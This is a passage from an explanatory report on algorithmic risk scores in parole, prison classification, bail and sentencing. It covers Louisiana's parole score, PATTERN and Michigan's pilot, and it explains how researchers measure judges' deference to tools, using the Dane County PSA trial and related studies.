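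Critics object to the rule for different reasons. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, said using employment history suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier people. She also said police arrest Black people for drug offences more often than white people, although both groups use drugs at about the same rate. Keith Jones, a former board member, wondered why the state should have a parole board at all if a score could take away its authority. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the rule might breach the constitutional ban on making a sentence harsher after the fact.

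It is hard to say how many people the score has kept in prison. In a January 2026 follow-up, ProPublica reported that the board had released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole at its old rate of 48%, the drop in hearings alone would have reduced releases to about 343. The rest of the fall came from a lower grant rate of 26%. That lower rate is hard to attribute to the score, because from August 2024 the people who got hearings were supposed to have low scores. The requirement for unanimous votes and Landry's five new appointees are more likely reasons.

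The score is not the only explanation for the fall in hearings. The law also tripled the time a prisoner must go without a major disciplinary offence. The board's director, Francis Abbott, pointed out that reforms in 2017 had made many more people eligible for parole, and that most of them had since left prison.

Despite the new rule, the board must still consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison. Its guidelines, quoted in The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look 'behind the curtain'* (2026), tell prisoners that therapy and hard work will improve their chances of "impressing the Committee as a low risk to society". But the formula had already determined that Alexander was not a low risk, and his therapy and hard work did not count.

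### What PATTERN opens and closes

Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole. The federal prison system comes fairly close with PATTERN, but PATTERN controls credits towards earlier transfer or release and does not involve a parole board.

PATTERN rates prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Under the First Step Act, prisoners at any level can earn ten days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, unless they were convicted of one of many excluded offences. Those rated minimum or low risk earn 15 days instead if their rating has not risen over two assessments. After 360 days of programmes, a prisoner would have 180 days of credit at the higher rate and 120 at the lower.

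The category matters even more when a prisoner wants to use his credits. He can put them towards an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, but he normally needs to be in the minimum or low category to do so. A prisoner in the medium category could therefore collect credits for years and be unable to use them.

He can still petition the warden, who may approve the transfer if she finds that he would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk and is unlikely to reoffend. If Ruben and Carl were federal prisoners with medium ratings, Ruben might persuade her and Carl almost certainly would not. On paper, PATTERN passes the test as decision support, and a medium rating works like a default that is hard to overcome. If wardens turned down every petition, PATTERN would be decision replacement in practice.

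PATTERN also differs from TIGER by counting recent misconduct and completed programmes as well as age and criminal record, so a prisoner can do something to lower his score. This makes the tool less harsh but no less binding under the fixed-output test, which concerns what an official can do once the score exists. Even a formula that included every relevant fact could leave her with nothing to decide.

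### Michigan's pilot

Michigan is preparing to test a new system whose place on the scale is still unclear. The system will estimate a prisoner's risk of future violence and help set his security level. The state's prisons department plans to start the pilot at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, according to a press release reproduced by a local radio station (Mathews 2026, *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*). Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped develop the system.

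Michigan has four such levels for its general prison population, numbered I, II, IV and V. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, people at Level I have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release, while people at Level V live under close supervision. Those at lower levels may also have more access to job training and higher education. A high score could therefore keep a prisoner out of some courses that might later help him make a case for parole.

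Under the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Michigan Administrative Code* (version current in September 2024), a committee appointed by the warden decides most security levels. It must choose the least restrictive level consistent with safety and the prisoner's needs, and a prisoner who objects may file a grievance. If this rule applies to the pilot, the new score should be a recommendation or, at most, a default. But Cartwright (2026) pointed out in the Newsweek article *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the department has not said whether staff can override the new classifications.

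Cartwright also noted that the department had not explained how it arrived at its main claim, that the system would predict violence about 30% more accurately. If the figure referred to the AUC, a 30% increase would take a tool from 0.70 to 0.91, far above anything in the reviews of pretrial and sentencing tools. It might instead mean that the system identifies 30% more of the people who later become violent, which would be less impressive if it also flagged many more people who do not. The committee would need to know what the figure meant before judging how much weight to give the score.

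FOX 2 Detroit calls the system artificial intelligence, but the department does not use that term in its announcement. The label matters less to how binding the score is than the timing of the data. The system will use data in real time, whereas staff now collect it on a schedule. Suppose a prisoner at Level II gets into a fight and his score rises overnight. The committee still decides if the higher score only prompts it to look at his case, but the outcome is automatic if he moves to Level IV and the committee hears about it afterwards. The Georgia Department of Corrections has a policy of the first kind, in which staff hold a review when a prisoner's computer-generated security level crosses a threshold.

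Staff may also find it easier to override a score in one direction than the other. CBS News reported that Byron Osborn, president of the Michigan prison officers' union, believes the state houses prisoners at lower security levels than their behaviour warrants. A committee that agreed with him might readily override a low score but hesitate to override a high one. High scores would then be close to binding, even if the rules allowed the committee to override them.

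### Moving along the scale without a new law

Louisiana's legislators voted for the change in the state's parole rules, but a police force or a prison can make a similar change gradually through ordinary management.

Decision support might start to become decision replacement when managers log departures from the score. This is sensible, since managers need to know when staff reject the tool to judge whether it works. Georgia goes further and reviews prisoners every twelve months if an override determined their security level. Next, managers might ask staff to give reasons only when they depart from the score, as Utah's policy requires. This also has a good justification, because officials who must write down their reasons may notice that they are poor ones. Finally, managers might cut staff, perhaps because the tool was supposed to save time.

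An example with invented figures shows how these steps could combine. An officer has 400 minutes a day for decisions and receives 20 files. She takes 15 minutes to read each one, so reading them all takes 300 minutes. An override takes another 20 minutes because she has to write out her reasons, so she has time for five a day. Then the prison cuts one job in five, and each remaining officer receives 25 files. Reading them takes 375 minutes, which leaves time for one override.

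| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Files per day | 20 | 25 |
| Minutes spent reading | 300 | 375 |
| Minutes left for overrides | 100 | 25 |
| Overrides she has time for | 5 | 1 |
| Largest possible share of overrides | 25% | 4% |

Her legal powers and the formula have not changed. She could still override the score in any one case, but she can no longer do so in every case that deserves it. If three of her 25 files describe someone like Ruben, at least two of those prisoners will get the decision that matches the score. She could make time by reading less of each file, but then she might not find out which prisoners are like Ruben.

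Managers could avoid this by allowing more time for difficult files, or by requiring reasons for some decisions that match the score as well as for those that depart from it. The policies in Georgia and Utah are examples of single steps and do not show that officials there have stopped using their judgement. The closest documented case to decision replacement is still the rise in the OGRS threshold for a full assessment in England and Wales.

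In the invented prison, logged overrides would have fallen from as many as 25% of cases to 4% or fewer. Managers could not tell from the log alone whether this meant that the tool had improved and staff had fewer reasons to disagree with it, though they might assume so.

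## How deference is measured

To measure deference, researchers need to find out, or at least estimate, what an official would have decided without the system's advice. An override log, like the one in the invented prison, can't show this.

### Agreement and overrides

The two simplest measures need only the decisions and the outputs:

agreement rate = decisions that match the output ÷ all decisions

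override rate = decisions that depart from the output ÷ all decisions

If every output points to one action, the two rates add up to 100%.

A high agreement rate may only mean that most cases are clear. If a 40-year-old with no record is accused of shoplifting, the tool will recommend release, and nearly any judge would grant it anyway. Some agreement is also due to chance. If a judge and a tool each randomly chose release in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the Dane County trial of the PSA, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen it, according to data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

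Frequent overrides don't rule out deference. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations might have decided differently from 50% of them if she hadn't seen them.

### The effect of showing the advice

A better measure compares decisions made with and without the advice. Let *A* be the recommendation, *D*(1) the official's decision if she sees it, and *D*(0) her decision if she does not. Then:

effect of showing advice = Pr[*D*(1) = *A*] − Pr[*D*(0) = *A*]

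One measure of deference is how often people's decisions match the algorithm's recommendation when they see it, minus how often they match when they don't. Two hypothetical agencies, each with 1,000 cases, show how much the subtraction matters.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the output, with advice | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that would match it without advice | 920 | 600 |
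| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Effect of showing advice | 3 percentage points | 35 percentage points |
| Share of disagreements that the advice removes | 30 of 80 (38%) | 350 of 400 (88%) |

The agencies' override logs would look the same, but the advice changes about 30 decisions in Agency A and about 350 in Agency B. These are net figures. In Agency A, for example, 50 officials might have moved towards the advice and 20 away from it, perhaps because those 20 distrust computers.

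Even in Agency B, some of the 350 changed decisions may not reflect deference. The tool may have drawn attention to an old conviction that an officer had missed, and an officer who checks the conviction and changes her mind has used her own judgement. The measure can also miss deference. An officer in Agency A who stops reading a file once she has seen the score, when she would otherwise have read further, is deferring even if she reaches the same decision she would have reached without the tool.

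### How far a person moves towards the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. They calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a probation officer puts a man's risk of reoffending at 20%. The tool then puts it at 60%, and she revises her estimate to 50%. She has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If her first estimate had also been 60%, the weight would be undefined, because the two estimates would have been the same.

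Officers who respond to a tool in very different ways can have the same average weight. If ten officers average 0.5, all ten may have settled halfway between their own estimate and the tool's, or five may have copied the tool while five ignored it.

For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) places both measures in an older line of research on how people use advice from other people.

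These measures suit laboratories better than courts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Most participants were novices at the task. A judge does not normally record a decision before she opens the PSA printout. If researchers made her do so, she might think harder than usual or stick to her first answer out of pride. Asking officials how much they trust a tool is no substitute because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

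### Over-reliance and under-reliance

None of these measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Researchers do not always use "over-reliance" in this sense. Raees and Papangelis found that many studies count every acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice and so wasn't misled by it. Other studies therefore consider only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They measure how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice ("relative AI reliance"), and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice ("relative self-reliance").

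Both kinds of error can occur without changing average accuracy. Suppose three officials each decide the same 1,000 cases. Each would get 700 right without advice, and the tool gets 750 right. Each official initially disagrees with the tool in 350 cases, and she is right in 150 of these and the tool in 200. She does not change her mind when she and the tool agree.

| | Ignores the tool | Sometimes follows it | Always follows it |
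|---|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice (out of 150) | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Rejects right advice (out of 200) | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 700 | 700 | 750 |

The official who sometimes follows the tool makes 60 mistakes she would have avoided without it and avoids 60 she would have made. Her accuracy is the same as it would be without the advice, although the advice changes the decisions for 120 people. If she could always tell when the tool was right, she would make 900 correct decisions.

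The official who always follows the tool does better than the other two without using any judgement, so an increase in accuracy can't show that officials are using advice thoughtfully. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants made more correct decisions when they received more detailed advice with explanations, but this was because they followed the AI more often, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Across the experiment, they overrode 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which suggests only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

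Percentages from different studies can also be hard to compare because they are calculated from different sets of cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead counts only the cases in which a person first disagreed with wrong advice. In the invented example, the 60 new mistakes would be 9% of the 700 cases the official first got right, but 40% of the 150 cases in which she disagreed with wrong advice.

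### The selective labels problem

An experimenter usually knows which answer was right, but a court may never find out, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions select which outcomes (the "labels"), such as a new arrest, anyone can observe.

Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 60 of them, and police later arrest 15 of those, or 25%. The 40 detained defendants might not have had the same arrest rate, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that isn't in the tool's data (*U* in the earlier notation), such as a threat to a witness. Without further assumptions, the arrest rate if all 100 had been released could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 40 would have been arrested, to 55%, if all of them would have been.

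The problem affects the tools as well as the people who use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk assessment tools are supposed to predict.

Some overrides are easier to check than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there were no records when they had refused a loan that the system would have approved. Similarly, if a judge releases someone against the tool's recommendation, that person's later behaviour gives some evidence about her choice, but if she detains someone the tool would have released, there is no such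 evidence. A court that checked its overrides against later arrests would therefore find only mistaken releases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against treating a judge's decision as a forecast, because judges also weigh aims such as deterrence. Researchers call this difficulty the omitted payoff problem.

Researchers can measure the effect of advice on decisions despite selective labels, because decisions are always visible. Selective labels matter when researchers want to know whether the advice, or the official who followed it, was right.

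### Random assignment of advice

D'Amour notes that a researcher can run a tool on any past case but cannot observe an official deciding the same case both with and without advice. A randomised trial compares groups of cases instead. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. According to Imai and colleagues, the judge received a PSA printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into one group. Any difference in the judge's decisions between the two groups must therefore be due to the printout or to chance.

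A trial can also show whether advice reduced mistakes, even though some outcomes remain hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this mathematically, and a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases in each group illustrates it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and later arrested | 150 | 155 |
| Released and not arrested | 550 | 565 |
| Detained, outcome if released unknown | 300 | 280 |

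Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. That number is unknown, but the judge released 15 more of these people when she had advice, so she must have detained 15 fewer. She also released five more people who were later arrested. The advice prevented ten errors on balance if the two kinds of error count equally, but it did more harm than good if a county considers a new crime more than three times as bad as a needless detention.

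This reasoning is valid only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that his score was high and he behaved differently as a result, the comparison would be unreliable. Advice in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in later cases. A judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases may learn how it weighs a pending charge and start weighing it the same way in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. Researchers in Dane County looked only at each person's first arrest in the study, which prevents one kind of spillover but doesn't stop a judge from applying what she learned in earlier cases.

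The trial also could not separate deference to a recommendation from the use of new information. The printout contained the recommendation, the scores and the facts behind them, while in cases without the printout the judge saw only some of those facts. As Ben-Michael and colleagues explain in their earlier paper, the trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's advice but not the content of that advice, so it gives no direct evidence about how a different recommendation would have worked.

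No one let the PSA decide cases alone. Researchers can calculate what it would have recommended, but they can only give a range for how well it would have performed. The uncertainty comes from people the judge did not release without bail but the tool would have.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She used a natural experiment, one that no researcher had planned, in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. She concluded that the recommendations affected decisions independently of the predictions.

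### Score cut-offs

If a tool hasn't been tested in a randomized trial, researchers can sometimes measure deference by using its score thresholds. Suppose a tool gives scores from 1 to 100 and labels anyone with 50 or more "high risk". People who score 49 and 50 should be almost identical apart from the label. If judges detain 30% of those who score 49 and 45% of those who score 50, the label probably accounts for most of the gap, because a single point should add far too little risk to explain it.

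This works only if nothing else changes at 50. A policy that gives everyone above the line a longer hearing could produce the same gap, and so could an officer who leaves out a minor conviction to keep a man below the line. The scale must also be fine enough that people just above and just below the line are alike. On the PSA's six-point scale for new arrest, they may not be, because a one-point change such as Daniel's move from 5 to 4 at the age of 23 reflects a real difference in the facts.

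A cut-off study measures the effect of one label compared with another. It cannot show how judges treat people who score 10 or 90, whose labels they may pay less attention to. It also cannot show how judges would decide without the tool, because everyone in the comparison has a score.

### Random assignment of judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. This helps with selective labels, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats these differences as an "instrument", a source of variation unrelated to the defendants.

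Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, and police arrest 90 of them. The lenient judge releases 900, and police arrest 180 of them. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released, she releases another 300 people, and police arrest 90 of those. So about 30% of the people only the lenient judge would release would be arrested if released, compared with 15% of the people both would release. A researcher could then check whether the tool would have identified the riskier people among the 300.

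The calculation fails if the lenient judge detains some people whom the strict one would have released, which could happen if the lenient judge is tougher on domestic violence, for example. The calculation also gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research that addresses this group by simulating a range of assumptions about them.

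Randomly assigning judges to cases does not vary the algorithm's advice, so it cannot by itself show that anyone deferred to that advice. Here it mainly helps researchers assess whether overrides were mistakes.

### Safe, preventable and risky cases

An average effect of zero could mean that the advice changed nothing, or that it made a judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others. To find out who is affected, Imai and colleagues divide defendants into "principal strata", groups defined by what each person would do under either decision. In a safe case, the defendant would not offend whether the judge detained or released him. In a preventable case, he would offend only if released. In a risky case, he would offend either way, which is possible because "detention" in their study means cash bail, and a defendant who pays it goes free.

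They assume that detention never causes anyone to offend, which rules out a fourth group. The assumption may not always hold, and they acknowledge that someone who struggles to raise bail money might turn to crime. Even with the assumption, an observer can place only some defendants in a group.

| | Offends | Does not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases him | Preventable or risky | Safe |
| Judge detains him | Risky | Safe or preventable |

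The effect of advice within a group is the detention rate with advice minus the detention rate without it:

effect in a group = Pr[*D*(1) = detain | group] − Pr[*D*(0) = detain | group]

Useful advice should have a positive effect in preventable cases and a negative effect in safe cases. In risky cases, the desirable direction depends on how much a community values detention that does not prevent the offence.

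Researchers can sometimes learn the direction of an effect without learning its size. In a hypothetical example, 28% of defendants offend when the judge has no advice and 26% when she has it. Safe and risky people behave the same whatever she decides, so she must have detained more of the preventable cases, the people who offend only if released. The advice raised their detention rate by 20 percentage points if they make up 10% of all defendants, but by only 10 points if they make up 20%.

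To estimate the size, Imai and colleagues need the stronger assumption that their data include everything the judge knew that was relevant to both the decision and the defendant's behaviour. This is doubtful because the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job or family, none of which was in the data. The researchers therefore ran a sensitivity analysis to see how much the results would change if such hidden facts made the judge's decisions and the defendants' behaviour more closely related than they appear in the data.

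The later method by Ben-Michael and colleagues avoids this assumption because it uses only what a person would do if released without cash bail. It therefore cannot show whether cash bail would have prevented an offense, and it counts cash bail as the correct decision even for someone who would have offended anyway.

Neither method shows why the judge changed her decisions. If a tool were accurate enough, a judge who copied its recommendations without reading the case files would detain more preventable cases and fewer safe ones. A judge who considered each recommendation carefully might do the same.

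## Evidence from bail, sentencing and parole

The best evidence on whether judges defer to a risk score comes from the Dane County trial of the PSA, which randomly assigned whether the judge received the score at a bail hearing. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but most of the published analysis uses data on 1,891 people from the first twelve months. The judge saw a PSA printout for 948 of them and decided the other 943 cases without one.

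### What the judge did with the advice

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, according to the table of decisions that Ben-Michael and colleagues published. The rate was about 70% when judges had not seen it, so showing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect was probably between 2 and 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA, which seems to be a slip.

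Without the printout, the judge disagreed with the PSA in about 30 of every 100 cases. With the printout, that number fell by five or six, or 19%, a smaller share than in either of the hypothetical agencies used earlier to explain the measure (38% and 88%).

The same table also shows which way the judge moved.

| What the PSA recommended | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing the PSA |
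|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Imai and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little average effect on the judge's decisions, because its advice moved the judge towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, and these changes almost cancelled out. Someone who looked only at how many people got cash bail would have wrongly concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

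The judge rejected cash bail in nearly half of the cases where the printout recommended it, so the judge was not automatically following the recommendations.

The final results cover the whole trial and a two-year follow-up. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) describe the shift towards the recommendations as modest but statistically significant. They give the example of people who scored 5 for new criminal arrest, as did Daniel, the invented shoplifting suspect. The county's grid recommended cash bail for people with that score.

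| Decision for people who scored 5 for new arrest | PSA not available | PSA available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Because of the PSA, about 13 in every 100 people like Daniel did not get a signature bond, and most of them had to pay $500 or less instead. This shift is more than twice the average in the interim data. An effect that looks modest across a whole court can be considerably larger for the people the tool rates as risky.

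The interim data also showed a possible difference between men and women, although the PSA does not use sex as an input. Without the PSA, 79% of women and 74% of men got a signature bond, compared with 84% of women and 72% of men with it. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so the increase among them could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive.

It is also unclear whom the judge was deferring to. According to Griffin and colleagues, the prosecution and the defence could see the PSA whenever the judge could. A prosecutor who sees a 5 might ask for bail with more confidence, and the judge might then follow the prosecutor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni of bail judges who claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If the Dane County judge also followed the prosecutor,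 part of the 5.6 points reflects deference to a lawyer who had read the score.

### Why crime and missed hearings did not change

Griffin and colleagues found that including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in hearings made no significant difference to new crime, violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. Of the people whose hearings included the PSA, 28% went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Officials had hoped the tool would improve these outcomes.

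The researchers offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between risky and safe people in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

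The second explanation limits what the trial's crime rate can show about deference. If the judge had copied every recommendation, about 21 decisions in 100 would have been harsher and 9 more lenient. If only 5% of people respond to bail, the harsher decisions would have prevented about one offence and the lenient ones would have allowed about half of one. A trial of this size could not have detected such a change. The flat crime rate is therefore consistent both with a judge who mostly ignored the PSA and with one who followed it completely, and only the data on decisions can be used to distinguish them.

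### The judge, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and by the PSA alone. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. This measure does not depend on whether bail works.

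The PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a violent crime. It also did not make the judge noticeably better at rejecting bad recommendations. The judge's decisions moved towards the PSA in about one case in 18, and these changes did not make the decisions more accurate on balance.

The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge, imposing more needless cash bail, especially on non-white defendants. A judge who always followed its recommendations would have imposed cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the actual rate of about 25%.

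How much worse this is depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. When the outcome was violent crime, the data showed the judge doing better than the PSA if a needless cash bail is at least 35% as bad as a violent crime by someone on a signature bond. Many people would put the figure much lower, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. When the outcome was a missed hearing, the data showed the judge doing better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as the missed hearing. The data did not show the PSA doing better at any ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

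The researchers also examined when judges should be shown the PSA. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. Even that would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point. They then gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the researchers tried only one way of prompting it.

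They present all of these results as an illustration of their method on interim data, not as the trial's final word.

### Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003, mainly so that judges would send fewer low-risk people to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used it. The study used data from ordinary sentencing rather than a randomized trial, so its evidence that the tool caused the observed changes is weaker than the evidence from Dane County.

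According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer ones.

These departures are hard to evaluate as a group. A judge who spares an employed man from prison may be thinking that he would lose his job, which is a reason for leniency even if the forecast is right. The longer sentences for Black defendants look more like bias, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi tentatively read them that way. If they are right, Black defendants in Virginia would have been better off in this respect with judges who deferred more.

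Stevenson and Doleac also found that the tool's influence on sentences fell over time. This is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that judges defer more to a tool the longer they use it. However, the Virginia tool was mainly meant to encourage leniency. A simulation in the same study suggests that judges who always followed it would have given shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending. Judges may tire of lenient advice sooner than strict advice, because the public is more likely to hear about a crime by someone a judge spared than about someone a judge locked up needlessly. The Virginia results cannot show whether a stricter tool's influence would also have faded.

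Research on bail in Kentucky also relies on court records. Imai and colleagues classify two studies of the state's bail decisions, Stevenson (2018) and Albright (2019), as observational.

In her later paper, which used the natural experiment described earlier, Albright suggests that recommendations influence judges because a lenient one shields them from blame. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is probably safe to release but worries about the headlines if she is wrong. A recommendation of release could sway her without changing her opinion of the risk, because she could point to it afterwards. This still counts as deference, since she would have decided differently without the recommendation. It differs from automation bias because she may have checked the case thoroughly, and her decision may even be better than the one she would have made without it.

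### Which judges gain by overriding

A high override rate is reassuring only if the overrides are good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges that used the random assignment of cases to get around the selective labels problem. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that overrides were common and that some judges did better than the algorithm while others did worse.

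To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm did not have, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's view. They then trained a model to predict the decisions of the more and less successful judges. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the more successful judges but worsened them for the less successful ones.

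In the notation used earlier, the more successful judges seem to have responded to *U*, the relevant facts missing from the tool's data, and the less successful ones to *ε*, the noise. The more successful judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will miss court or offend.

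The explanation is at most suggestive, because it rests on only 62 judges. But if the basic finding is right, a defendant can learn little about his own hearing from the average quality of overrides in a court. A rule that discouraged overrides would protect some defendants from a judge's hunch about their address, but it would also stop more perceptive judges in the same court from using what they had noticed.

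### Pooled studies and laboratory experiments

In 2019 Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in a meta-analysis, *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements, and release*. Introducing a risk assessment instrument was associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe these reductions as small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, a substantial change for a court system. An odds ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

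Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the underlying studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Such studies typically compare a court before and after it adopts a tool. A county that adopts one to reduce its jail population will often take other steps toward that goal at the same time, and the comparison may attribute the effects of those steps to the tool. A fall in incarceration also would not show whether judges deferred to the tool or used it thoughtfully.

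In *Disparate impact of risk assessment instruments*, Lawson and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed 21 articles. They found little evidence that the tools had affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but few of the studies were of high quality.

Laboratory experiments are much more tightly controlled. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked lay people to predict what defendants would do and showed some of them an algorithm's forecast. Those who saw the forecast predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The forecasts reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, participants responded to the forecasts differently depending on the defendant's race.

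In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi also used lay participants, who changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. People have no reason to change a prediction that the advice confirms, so the rate among disagreements would be higher. If participants had already agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, which is only an assumption here, they would have changed their predictions in about 23% of disagreements, close to the 19% in Dane County.

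Neither experiment is a good guide to how judges behave. Lay participants have no professional pride in their judgement, which could make them defer more than judges would, but they have no backlog of cases and no fear of criticism in the press, which could make them defer less. They also made predictions without having to decide whether anyone went to jail.

### The 2026 review's verdict on over-reliance

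Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions". In their view, the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on the tools or use them as mental shortcuts, and this should calm fears of automation bias among lawyers. They base this mainly on the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides in several studies and the tool's declining influence in Virginia.

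The studies support part of this. The Dane County figures show that the judge did not simply follow the algorithm. But the data do not fully support the claim about over-reliance.

A null result on errors does not rule out over-reliance, because new mistakes can cancel out avoided ones. The null result is also imprecise. In the interim data, 28.0% of people without a PSA and 27.3% of people with one committed a new crime. This difference is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a fall of almost five percentage points to a rise of three.

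Averages can also hide deference in close cases. Suppose that in 89 cases out of 100 the judge has a firm view and the PSA makes no difference. The other 11 are so close that the judge would have agreed with the PSA about half the time by chance, but now lets it decide every time. Agreement would rise by about 5.6 points, as it did in Dane County. A judge who gave the PSA a little weight in every case, but never let it decide, could produce the same increase.

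At least one hearing in the county resembled the first pattern. PBS Wisconsin, a public broadcaster, reported on a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. Asmus, the official in charge, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

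This might have been deference, or Asmus might have been leaning towards a signature bond anyway and mentioned the PSA as a supporting reason. Using a score to break a tie is also not obviously wrong, since something has to break it. But if officials regularly settle close calls in this way, then a court can have a high override rate and still leave its hardest decisions to the formula. (Asmus also announced the PSA's advice in front of the defendant, which, for the reason given earlier, could slightly distort the trial's results if hearings like this one were part of it.)

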